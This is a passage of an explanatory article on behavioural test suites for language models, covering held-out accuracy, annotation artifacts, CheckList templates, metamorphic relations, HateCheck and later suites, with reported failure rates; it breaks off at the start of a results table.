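# Behavioural test suites for language models: templates, expert-written counterfactuals, and what they miss

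## What behavioural tests are and why accuracy on held-out data is not enough

A behavioural test checks a language model by its answers alone. The tester writes inputs that exercise one skill, which researchers call a capability, such as handling negation or working out whom a pronoun refers to, and compares the model's answers with those a competent reader would give. The tester does not need access to the model's internal workings or training data, so the same test can be used on a research model and a commercial online service. A test suite is a collection of such tests, usually for many capabilities. The founding work appeared between 2019 and 2022, after researchers had begun to distrust accuracy on held-out data, the standard measure of a model's quality.

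To measure accuracy on held-out data, researchers gather many examples, pay people to label each one with its correct answer, and keep a random part of the collection out of training. Accuracy is the share of these held-out examples that the trained model gets right. The procedure is cheap and gives a single number that anyone can use to rank models.

Accuracy on held-out data can mislead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested two sentiment classifiers, which are programs that sort text into positive, negative and sometimes neutral. They had made the classifiers by training the language models BERT and RoBERTa on sentences from film reviews, and the two scored 92.7% and 94.8% on that dataset. On short sentences such as "The food is not poor.", where either "positive" or "neutral" counted as right, the BERT classifier failed 13.2% of the time and the RoBERTa classifier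 2.6%. When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.", the failure rates were 84.8% for BERT and 7.2% for RoBERTa. The three commercial services in the study did worse. Google's failed on 54.2% of the "not poor" sentences, and all three failed on at least 90% of those with the late negation.

Some form of negation occurred in 18% of the validation sentences from the film reviews, and the BERT classifier got 91.5% of those right. A likely reason it did so much worse on the airline sentences is that reviewers who write "not" tend to include other words that reveal their verdict, so a model can score well on the reviews without working out what "not" does. The change of subject from films to airlines may also account for some of the failures, but it is unlikely to explain an 84.8% failure rate on such plain sentences.

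### Gaps that training and test data share

When a dataset is split at random, the training and test data share its peculiarities. The best-documented case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 550,000 pairs of sentences. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction), or might be true (neutral). To build SNLI, paid online workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

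Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet the classifier got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it got 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for guessing.

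Certain words had given the labels away. "Sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often turn up in SNLI's contradictions, but as Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out, they almost never appear in an entailment example, in the training set or in the test set. The workers' habits explain why. Somebody who needs a quick contradiction of a caption about people doing things can write that they are asleep, and many of the photos showed dogs, which invites a cat. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured the strength of such clues with a conditional probability:

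p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

The probability of the label "contradiction" was 0.88 given the word "sleeping", 0.84 given "cat", and 1.00 given "Nobody", which occurred 52 times. In a dataset with three equally common labels, the probability given an uninformative word would be about 0.33.

Researchers call these traces of the workers' habits annotation artifacts. A shortcut is a rule that exploits them to get right answers on the dataset without the skill the dataset was meant to test. For example, the rule "if the hypothesis mentions sleeping, answer contradiction" fails on the premise "A man naps on a bench" with the hypothesis "A man is sleeping". But SNLI's workers seldom wrote such pairs, so the rule seldom fails this way on the test set. More test examples from the same source would not help, because such pairs would be just as rare among them.

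The existence of a shortcut does not prove that better models use it, so Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence by dividing the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They ran three strong models of the time on both parts. The best scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part, so its overall score overstated its ability. Still, 72.7% is about twice what guessing would give, and some hard examples may be hard for reasons unrelated to artifacts. These results suggest that the models combined shortcuts with some real ability, in proportions that cannot be determined from overall accuracy.

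Not every regularity in the data is a fault. Poliak and colleagues found that a model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. On one of the six, a set of sentences about the participants in events, the model did well partly because it had learnt that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. A good reader also uses this kind of knowledge about the world.

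Cleaning the data afterwards is hard. Suppose a researcher deletes every contradiction containing the word "no". The word now occurs only in neutral and entailment examples, and a model can learn the reverse shortcut. As Gururangan and colleagues stress, the fault lies in which examples the workers wrote, even though each example in SNLI may be correct.

Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes the same kind of give-away words in hypotheses that GPT-4, Llama and Mistral wrote. A very small number of these words was enough to classify the hypotheses accurately. Many came straight from the prompt. For example, "sitting" and "couch" marked Mistral's contradictions, and both appear in "The pets are sitting on a couch", the sample contradiction that SNLI's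 guidelines gave the human workers.

### Ideas from software engineering and linguistics

Software engineers have long dealt with programs that pass their usual checks and fail elsewhere. In black-box testing, the engineer compares what a program does with what it should do, without looking at the code. A unit test checks one small component, such as whether a sorting function given 3, 1, 2 returns 1, 2, 3. A neural language model has no separate component for negation, but a tester can still write short sentences that require understanding "not" and very little else. Ribeiro and colleagues used unit tests as the pattern for the simplest kind of test in CheckList, their method for building test suites.

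A unit test requires somebody to know the right answer. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program passes a test, and many programs have no practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network, a result nobody can easily confirm when the network is large. If all connections run both ways, however, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester can run the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, at least one is wrong. If they agree, both may still be wrong, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

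The rule that links the two runs is a metamorphic relation. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes it as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that if the two inputs stand in relation Rᵢ, the two outputs must stand in relation Rₒ. For a sentiment classifier, Rᵢ might be "the second complaint is the same as the first except for the city's name" and Rₒ "the sentiment is the same". An engineer writes the relation once and can then apply it to millions of unlabelled sentences. Such relations are less reliable for language than for arithmetic, because a paraphrase can slightly change a sentence's meaning, and the test then requires equal answers where a careful reader would give different ones.

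In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in a single sound, such as "let" and "lit", which show that English speakers treat the two vowels as distinct. *BLiMP* (Warstadt and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to sentences. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering 12 kinds of grammatical phenomenon, and the sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical detail. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces one pair, "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, and in that evaluation it passes if its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) is higher for the grammatical sentence. Because the two sentences share almost everything else, a preference for one must come from the detail in which they differ. Researchers also don't need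 to train a classifier on top of the model, which would introduce a training set with its own gaps.

### Challenge sets before 2020

Collections of purpose-written test sentences are older than neural language models. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace these collections, which they call challenge sets or test suites, back to the evaluation of machine translation around 1990. One suite from 1996 covered quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis and other aspects of meaning. Researchers at the time already recognised that purpose-written suites offer systematic coverage and control over the data, while samples of ordinary text reflect what people actually write. The suites then went out of fashion for about two decades. Belinkov and Glass speculate that large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced them.

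Behavioural test suites came back into use in the 2010s, mostly for natural language inference and machine translation and mostly in English. Handwritten sets typically held a few hundred examples, although one translation suite reached about 10,000. Sets built by programs were far larger. One researcher obtained close to 100,000 pairs by changing gender and number in existing translations, and a program extracted more than a million examples for testing subject-verb agreement from ordinary text. The large automatic sets tended to cover fewer distinct phenomena than the small handwritten ones.

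A researcher who fills fixed sentence patterns from word lists controls exactly which words occur and how often, but the resulting sentences can read oddly. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for this, noting that its patterns often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. When a model fails on such a sentence, the cause may be the grammar or just the odd content.

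Belinkov and Glass also point out that a low score can be hard to interpret. Some challenge sets deliberately use extreme cases, and whether a system should handle those depends on its purpose. This objection doesn't apply to "The food is not poor", because any product that processes customer reviews will encounter sentences like it.

### Three families of test, and adversarial examples

Since 2020, researchers have built behavioural tests in three main ways. Some fill in templates, which are sentences with slots. Others apply a systematic change to existing inputs and compare the model's answers before and after. In the third approach, specialists edit existing examples by hand so that the correct answer usually changes, as in the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. All three differ from adversarial examples, though readers often confuse them with these.

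| Kind of input | Where it comes from | The correct answer | The model fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template case | A tester fills slots from word lists | The tester knows it in advance | Its answer differs from the known one |
| Before-and-after change | A program or person alters an input by a set rule | Stays the same, or moves in a known direction | Its two answers break the expected relation |
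| Expert-written counterfactual | A specialist edits an example by hand | Usually changes | It gives a wrong answer to the edited example |
| Adversarial example | A search looks for a small change that alters the model's answer | Stays the same | The search succeeds |

Belinkov and Glass state the adversarial search formally. Given a model f and an input x, find the x′ that solves

min ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = l, f(x′) = l′, l ≠ l′

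The formula defines the nearest input to which the model gives a different label, but it does not include the correct label. This does little harm with photographs, because a change too small to see does not alter what the picture shows. In text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a small distance does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Researchers therefore add restrictions, such as lists of permitted synonyms, or ask people to judge the results.

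Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of their own. A classifier fails an adversarial example if a misspelling in "The food is good" changes its answer from positive to negative, even though the meaning is the same. It fails one of theirs if it still answers "positive" when the sentence becomes "The food is not good". A model that ignored most of its input would do very well on the misspelling but fail on the negation.

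Changes that should not affect the answer are closer to adversarial changes, but an adversarial tester searches for changes that make the model fail. A tester who swaps city names in 500 complaints fixes the rule first and then counts failures, so the count measures how often that swap changes the model's answer. An adversarial search stops when it finds a failure. It can show that a weakness exists, which matters to someone worried about deliberate attack, but it gives a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would run into it.

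### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

Nearly all the early evidence concerns models fine-tuned for one task. Fine-tuning continues training a general language model, such as BERT, on thousands of labelled examples until it assigns one of a few fixed labels to each input. The model can learn to exploit any gaps in those examples, which is how "cat" comes to signal contradiction.

People now mostly use general models by describing the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples. There is no particular reason for a model that was not trained specifically on SNLI to associate cats with contradiction, so the 2018 results do not carry over to it directly. SNLI may still have been in its training text, which outsiders can rarely check. Held-out testing is also harder to apply, because there may be no task-specific training set to hold data out from. Terragni observes that developers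 who needed no labelled data to build a system usually have none to test it with. Prompted models give open-ended answers, which can vary between runs, and several answers may be acceptable.

Failures under simple changes have nonetheless persisted. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 metamorphic relations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in roughly 560,000 tests. On average the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, and GPT-4, the best of them, did so in 14%. Some violations were false alarms, because the change had altered the meaning or both answers were acceptable. The researchers inspected 937 violations by hand and judged about 62% of them to be real faults. If that share held across all the tests, the average rate of real faults would be about 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026), which presents the software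 behind the study, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Prompting did not eliminate these failures in the three models, but all three are old by the standards of late 2026, so the study does not establish how common such failures are in the newest systems.

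## Building tests from templates

A program turns a template such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" into test cases by filling each slot with a word or phrase from a list, called a lexicon. Researchers used templates before CheckList. *BTC-SAM* (2025), a study of bias in sentiment classifiers, describes an older suite, EEC, with 8,640 test cases built from 11 handwritten templates. In CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure for deciding which templates to write, and the designers of several later suites borrowed it.

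### Choosing what to test

The tester first chooses capabilities to test. CheckList offers ten that apply to most language tasks, and its designers expect testers to add others specific to their own task.

| Capability | Example of what the model should get right |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | "This was a good flight." is positive |
| Taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms, categories) | Becoming "more vocal" is the same as becoming "more outspoken" |
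| Robustness | "thakns" is a misspelling of "thanks" |
| Named entities | A complaint about a flight to Denver is still a complaint if the flight goes to San Jose |
| Fairness | "I am a black woman." is neutral |
| Temporal order | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." is positive |
| Negation | "The food is not poor." is not negative |
| Coreference | "He" refers to Antonio when the other person mentioned is Melissa |
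| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" differs from "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" |
| Logic | If question A duplicates question B, then B duplicates A |

The tester then draws a matrix with the capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns. A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test (INV) changes an input in a way that should leave the answer alone, and a directional expectation test (DIR) changes it in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. Ribeiro and colleagues give part of the matrix for Google's sentiment service, with a failure rate in each cell:

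| Capability | MFT | INV | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

A cell can hold several tests or none. If a cell is empty, the tester can check whether she has forgotten a test or whether the combination makes no sense for the task. The named-entity row shows why one type of test is not enough. Google's service passed every test that used simple sentences in that row, but changing a place name in a real tweet changed its answer about a fifth of the time.

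### From a template to a failure rate

The 76.4% in the matrix comes from the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". To see how such a number arises, suppose that a tester writes these three lexicons:

- NEGATION (4 entries): didn't, don't, can't say I, wouldn't say I
- POS_VERB (5 entries): love, like, enjoy, admire, appreciate
- THING (10 entries): food, flight, service, seat, crew, pilot, airline, aircraft, cabin, staff

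The program forms the Cartesian product of the lexicons, which means every combination of one entry from each:

4 × 5 × 10 = 200 test cases

The first case is "I didn't love the food" and the last is "I wouldn't say I appreciate the staff". The tester sets one expected answer for the template, here "negative", and it applies to all 200 cases. She has to choose carefully, because some readers would call "I didn't love the food" lukewarm. If she agrees with them, she can also accept "neutral", as Ribeiro and colleagues did for sentences like "The food is not poor."

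She then runs the model on all 200 sentences and computes

failure rate = cases with an unexpected answer / all cases

At a failure rate of 76.4%, a model would get about 153 of the 200 wrong.

The 200 sentences contain only 19 different entries, so they are much less varied than 200 sentences from 200 writers. Suppose a model fails whenever the negation is "can't say I" and succeeds otherwise. It fails 50 of the 200 cases, or 25%. If the tester adds a fifth negation that the model handles well, the failure rate drops to 50 of 250, or 20%, although the model is the same. The failure rate therefore depends on the lexicons as well as the model. The tester would learn more by breaking the failures down by slot entry, which would immediately show that "can't say I" causes all of them.

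### Finding words for the slots

Thinking of words to fill a template is tedious, and people tend to stop after a few obvious ones. CheckList's software therefore gets suggestions from RoBERTa, a masked language model, which is a model trained to predict hidden words in text. When the tester types "I really {mask} the flight.", the software lists words that RoBERTa predicts for the gap, including "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret".

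All four are plausible English, but "regret" expresses the opposite feeling from the rest. RoBERTa suggests words that are likely in the context, whatever their sentiment, so the tester has to sort them into positive, negative and neutral lists, which she can reuse in other templates. If "regret" were missorted and replaced one of the five verbs in the example above, the program would produce 40 sentences like "I didn't regret the flight", all with the expected answer "negative". A model that classified them correctly would be marked wrong on 20% of the test.

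Some templates need no sorting, such as "This is a good {mask}", where almost any noun works because "good" makes the sentence positive. The software can also combine RoBERTa's suggestions with WordNet, a database of relations between words, to offer only synonyms that suit the sentence. It has ready-made lexicons for common slots, covering first names, cities, countries, nationalities and religions.

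### What CheckList found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019 and again in April 2020, with similar results. They ran the same tests on the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on film reviews. The table gives percentage failure rates on seven of the minimum functionality tests.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
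|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
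| "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

The results that look worst for BERT and RoBERTa, in the first two rows, are the least informative. Both models were trained on data with only two labels, positive and negative, so neither had learned to answer "neutral". Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds, but a classifier trained on two labels rarely gives a probability in that range. These failures are therefore weak evidence of whether the models understand "Australian" or "not private".

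That explanation doesn't apply to the commercial services, which have a neutral category and mostly used it correctly in the first row. They still failed in 40% to 74% of cases when "not" was added to a neutral sentence. They also failed nearly every sentence with a late negation, and 98% to 100% of those with neutral words between the negation and the verdict. The results for the question format suggest a possible cause. Microsoft's service failed on 9.0% of cases when the answer to "Do I think...?" was "Yes" and on 96.8% when it was "No". A program that detected "fantastic" and ignored the one-word answer would produce similar results.

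The two research models did better than the services on almost every test that did not depend on the neutral label. This surprised Ribeiro and colleagues, since the companies advertised their products for social media and improved them in response to customers' complaints. But BERT did worse than the services on one fairness test. It always labelled sentences of the form "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}" negative when the first slot held "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it held "Asian" or "straight". The services labelled all such sentences neutral.

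#### Duplicate questions

The second task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. BERT and RoBERTa had scored 91.1% and 91.3% on the standard dataset, both above human accuracy. In the tests, BERT failed 98.0% of the time, and RoBERTa 34.4%, on pairs that differ only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm and whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm. On pairs where one question used "he" and "her" and the other swapped the pronouns, BERT failed 79.0% of the time and RoBERTa 96.6%.

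A perfect score on one of these tests can also mislead. RoBERTa always distinguished becoming "a biased person" from becoming "a person who is not biased". But it failed 88.6% of the time on pairs like "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which should count as duplicates. Both results would follow if RoBERTa treated an extra "not" as a sign that two questions differ, regardless of what the rest of the sentence meant. Only the second test reveals this shortcut, because there it gives the wrong answer.

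#### Reading comprehension

In the third task, a model reads a short passage and answers a question about it. The model tested was a larger version of BERT that scored 93.2 out of 100 on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. It failed every time when given "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asked who is not an actor. It also failed every test of simple pronouns and of "the former" and "the latter". It failed 82.9% of the time on a test of the order of two events, and it confused a person's nationality with their job in 49.4% of cases.

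The researchers used one template to separate a failure of negation from a social stereotype. The passage was "{P1} is not a {PROF}, {P2} is." and the question was "Who is a {PROF}?" When the passage said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the genders were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The pattern reversed for "secretary", with the model wrongly choosing the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time.

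If the model had ignored "not", its answers would have depended on the order of the names and not on their gender. Averaging the two doctor results gives a failure rate of 46%, which would look like a moderate weakness in handling negation. The stereotype is visible only because the testers kept men's and women's names in separate lexicons.

### HateCheck, a suite designed by specialists

CheckList users choose their own tests. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) put far more work into choosing the tests for *HateCheck*, which covers only the detection of hate speech in English. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one.

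They first drew 59 candidate behaviours from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that deal with online hate. Most interviewees had no technical background but had long experience of moderation systems, and most had received such abuse themselves. Several worried that the systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, so the suite includes two tests of such counter-speech.

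Two practical rules cut the 59 candidate tests to 29. A test had to work on a single English text, without images or the surrounding conversation, and its cases had to have clear gold labels. The second rule excluded humour, because interviewees and researchers disagreed about when a joke is hateful. Because it requires clear labels, HateCheck leaves out some of the hardest decisions that moderators face.

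Eighteen of the 29 tests use hateful sentences, and the other eleven use harmless ones that resemble hateful ones as closely as possible, such as "I love [IDENTITY]" beside "I hate [IDENTITY]". These contrasts catch a classifier that flags every mention of a minority. The researchers generated 3,495 cases from 460 templates and wrote another 406 individually. They filled the identity slot with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

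To check the gold labels, the researchers trained ten annotators and had five of them judge each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers removed the other 22 cases, along with every case from the same templates. Removing only the 22 would have left some groups with fewer cases than others and made comparisons between groups unfair. After the removals, 3,728 cases remained.

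They tested two BERT classifiers, trained on two different collections of tweets, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. These are the failure rates in percent, computed as 100 minus the published accuracy:

| Cases | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 24.5 | 34.5 | 10.5 | 91.0 |
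| All harmless cases | 64.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 13.4 |
| Negated hate ("No [IDENTITY] deserves to die.") | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| All cases | 36.8 | 39.8 | 23.4 | 66.8 |

The overall failure rate depends heavily on the mix of cases, so the individual tests are more useful. Hateful cases make up 68.8% of the suite, and a program that called everything hateful would fail only 31.2% of it and beat both BERT classifiers. In the individual tests, the first three systems all react strongly to hateful phrases regardless of the words around them, so a platform using them may remove posts by people who object to abuse. SiftNinja has a low failure rate on negated hate because it called nearly everything harmless.

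The identity slot also made it possible to compare groups. The first BERT classifier failed on 65% of the cases about women and on 26% to 31% of those about each other group. The sentences were the same except for the group's name, so their grammar cannot explain the gap. The second classifier did worst on cases about disabled people, failing on 63% of them. Both classifiers have the same architecture, so the difference between them probably comes from their training data, though the 2020 study did not trace it to particular tweets.

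Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness on sentences like those in the test. The model may still miss hateful posts that combine a slur with profanity or use the slang of a particular forum.

### HateCheck in ten more languages

English templates rarely work when translated literally. In German, the words for a Jewish man are "der Jude" as the subject of a sentence and "den Juden" as its object, so a single identity slot would produce ungrammatical sentences. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) used separate slots for gender, number and case. Native-speaking specialists adapted the test cases for Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, and replaced idioms and insults that have no direct equivalent. The suite has 36,582 test cases, about 89% of them from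 templates.

Three native speakers checked every case, and they disagreed with the intended labels more often than the annotators of the English suite had. The specialists reviewed the disagreements, attributed most of them to annotators not following the guidelines, and kept all the cases. The specialists may well have been right, but keeping the disputed cases makes the labels depend more on their judgement. The published data includes the annotators' votes, so users can remove these cases.

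The researchers used the suite to test a multilingual model they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. They measured macro F1, which averages a model's scores on hateful and harmless texts so that the larger class does not dominate. The model scored 84.7 in Spanish, 76.3 in Italian and 73.3 in Portuguese on held-out tweets, but between 68 and 70 in all three on the suite. It failed more than half of the negated hate cases in every language tested, from 56% in Mandarin to 90% in Hindi.

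Hindi and Arabic had the lowest overall scores, 58.1 and 59.4, while Mandarin had the highest, 71.5, even though the fine-tuning data contained no Mandarin tweets. Poor transfer between distant languages may explain the Hindi and Arabic scores, but it does not explain the Mandarin score. The researchers suggest that the underlying model had seen more Mandarin than Hindi or Arabic in its original training text. Comparisons between languages are rough because the sentences are not translations of one another.

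### Templates for logical inference

The tests described so far mostly concern sentiment and abuse. Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) applied CheckList's method to natural language inference in *LoNLI*. They divided the task into 17 capabilities, including spatial, temporal and numerical reasoning, and wrote 363 templates in about 40 hours. Each template yields 1,000 examples. In one example, the premise is that Manchester is 67 miles from one city and 27 miles from another, and the model has to judge which is nearer.

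Five inference models that scored between 82% and 91% on MultiNLI got between 55% and 71% of the LoNLI examples right. They had little trouble with vocabulary and syntax, but much more with quantities, space, time and comparisons.

The scores also varied widely within a single template. For premises like "{NAME1}, but not {NAME2}, is a {PROFESSION}", the hypothesis that the second person has that profession always contradicts the premise. With men's names, BERT got 0% right when the profession was "engineer", 80% when it was "doctor" and 92% when it was "professor". The logic is the same in all three cases, so the template's average mainly reflects which professions were in the lexicon.

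Some gold labels are open to dispute. In one example, the premise is that toothpaste and eyeliner lie on a table and Jane asked for the eyeliner, and the hypothesis is that she did not ask for the toothpaste. Most people would assume this in conversation, but it does not follow logically, and the annotators split evenly between "entailment" and "neutral".

A template suite also stops being a good test once a model has trained on it. RoBERTa scored close to 100% on LoNLI after training on only 2% of the examples. When Tarunesh and colleagues trained it on all the capabilities except one, its accuracy on the missing capability averaged about 65%, so the near-perfect score came largely from familiarity with the templates. A new model could gain the same familiarity by accident if its training text includes a published suite.

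### Template suites for current models

Researchers still use HateCheck, now to test general models given a definition of hate speech in the prompt. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates for Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, averaged over several such definitions. All three models did worst on counter-speech that quotes hate. Llama-3 got 94% of these cases wrong, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%, all at least as bad as the BERT classifiers' results in 2020. On negated hate, Llama-3 failed 37% of the time and Flan-T5 22%, compared with at least 87% for the BERT classifiers and Perspective.

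The newer models seem to handle "not" better but still treat a quotation as if the writer endorsed it. The prompts may be part of the problem, since none of the old classifiers had to apply a written definition. The three models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of the strongest systems.

Counter-speech remains a weak point in newer work on other languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese with cases built from 655 English templates. Local specialists consulted each country's laws to choose the protected groups, so people living with HIV appear in the suites for the Philippines and Vietnam but not the other two. Language models drafted most of the translations, and native speakers corrected or replaced them. Three native speakers then judged each of 16,415 cases,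 and the researchers kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed with the intended label and found no fault in the wording.

The models Ng and colleagues tested had particular difficulty with slang, implicit hate and counter-speech. They attribute the low scores in some languages to scarce training data and linguistic complexity. They name Tagalog as the hardest language in the abstract but Vietnamese in the introduction.

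Other recent suites use templates to write requests to a chatbot, where there may be no single right answer. The builders of *IssueBench* (2025) extracted 3,916 templates for writing requests from real conversations with language models. They combined these with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways:

3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 prompts

They ran the suite on eight language models to look for a consistent tendency to favour or oppose a position. An individual case cannot fail as a CheckList case can, because one essay that argues for a policy may be what the user wanted, so only the pattern over many prompts counts. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) describes a smaller design for studying cognitive biases in language models, with 20 to 40 handwritten scenarios per bias and 25 versions of each.

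Taking templates from real conversations addresses the common complaint that template prompts sound like nothing a user would type. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) makes this complaint about older bias suites and adds that they often cannot distinguish a model that mentions a stereotype from one that acts on it. For example, a chatbot that completes a sentence about nurses with "she" may be reporting what people commonly assume. *AutoTestForge* (2025) notes that good templates are complicated to design and that suites organised by capability struggle to capture how capabilities interact. LoNLI has a few templates that combine several capabilities, such as "Evelyn is weaker than Billy but not Michael", which requires the model to handle a comparison, a negation and an omitted phrase together. If the model fails, the tester has to write simpler templates to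 find out which of the three caused the failure.

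## Tests that compare answers before and after a change

A tester who writes a template knows the right answer because she chose the words. Ten thousand customer tweets to an airline would have to be labelled by hand, which is slow. But she can test a model on them without labels by changing each tweet in a way whose effect on the right answer she knows, running the model on both versions and comparing its answers. CheckList's invariance tests (INV) and directional expectation tests (DIR) both work this way.

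Let f be the model, x an input and T a transformation, such as replacing one city's name with another. A metamorphic relation requires the two outputs to stand in some relation R:

R(f(x), f(T(x))) for every x to which T applies

In an INV test, R is equality. If p(x) is the probability that a sentiment classifier gives to "positive", the tester can require the same label, f(T(x)) = f(x), or allow the probability to move by a small tolerance τ:

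|p(T(x)) − p(x)| ≤ τ

A DIR test takes one of two forms. If T adds praise, the tester can require that the score does not fall by more than the tolerance:

p(T(x)) ≥ p(x) − τ

A tester can also specify the label a change should produce. Ribeiro and colleagues take the duplicate questions "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" and change "England" to "Turkey" in the second. The expected label is then "not duplicates".

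None of these formulas contains the gold label of the original input. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, she doesn't need to know whether the tweet was friendly, because an insult cannot make it friendlier. In the England example, the new label follows from the change itself.

A relation can also link more than two inputs, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies. For example, if question A duplicates both B and C, then B must duplicate C. In CheckList's version of this test, BERT failed 9.7% of the time and RoBERTa 8.5%.

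### What the tolerance does to the count

In CheckList, an INV case fails only if the predicted label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1. Because of the second condition, a case still passes if the probability starts near the threshold between labels and moves only slightly across it. The following table applies the rule to five invented tweets, where "positive" means a probability above 0.5.

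| Tweet | p before | p after | Movement | Label changes | CheckList result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 | Yes | Pass |
| B | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.14 | Yes | Fail |
| C | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | No | Pass |
| D | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes | Fail |
| E | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 | No | Pass |

The failure rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. With a tolerance of 0, tweet A also fails and the rate rises to 60%. With a tolerance of 0.2, only D fails and the rate drops to 20%. Tweet C passes at every tolerance, although its probability moves further than B's. If the tester dropped the condition about the label but kept the tolerance of 0.1, tweets B, C and D would fail.

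The right rule depends on how people use the model. A company can ignore tweet C if it only shows customers a label, but not if it ranks complaints by score. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing the probabilities the model gives to all possible answers, because a count of changed answers misses a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85. But these probabilities are not available for many commercial models.

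CheckList's DIR tests for added praise and insults do not check the label. A tweet still passes if its score drops from 0.90 to 0.82 after the tester adds praise, even though the score moved in the wrong direction.

### What CheckList's comparisons found

Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on unlabelled tweets addressed to airlines. The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
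|---|---|---|---|---|---|
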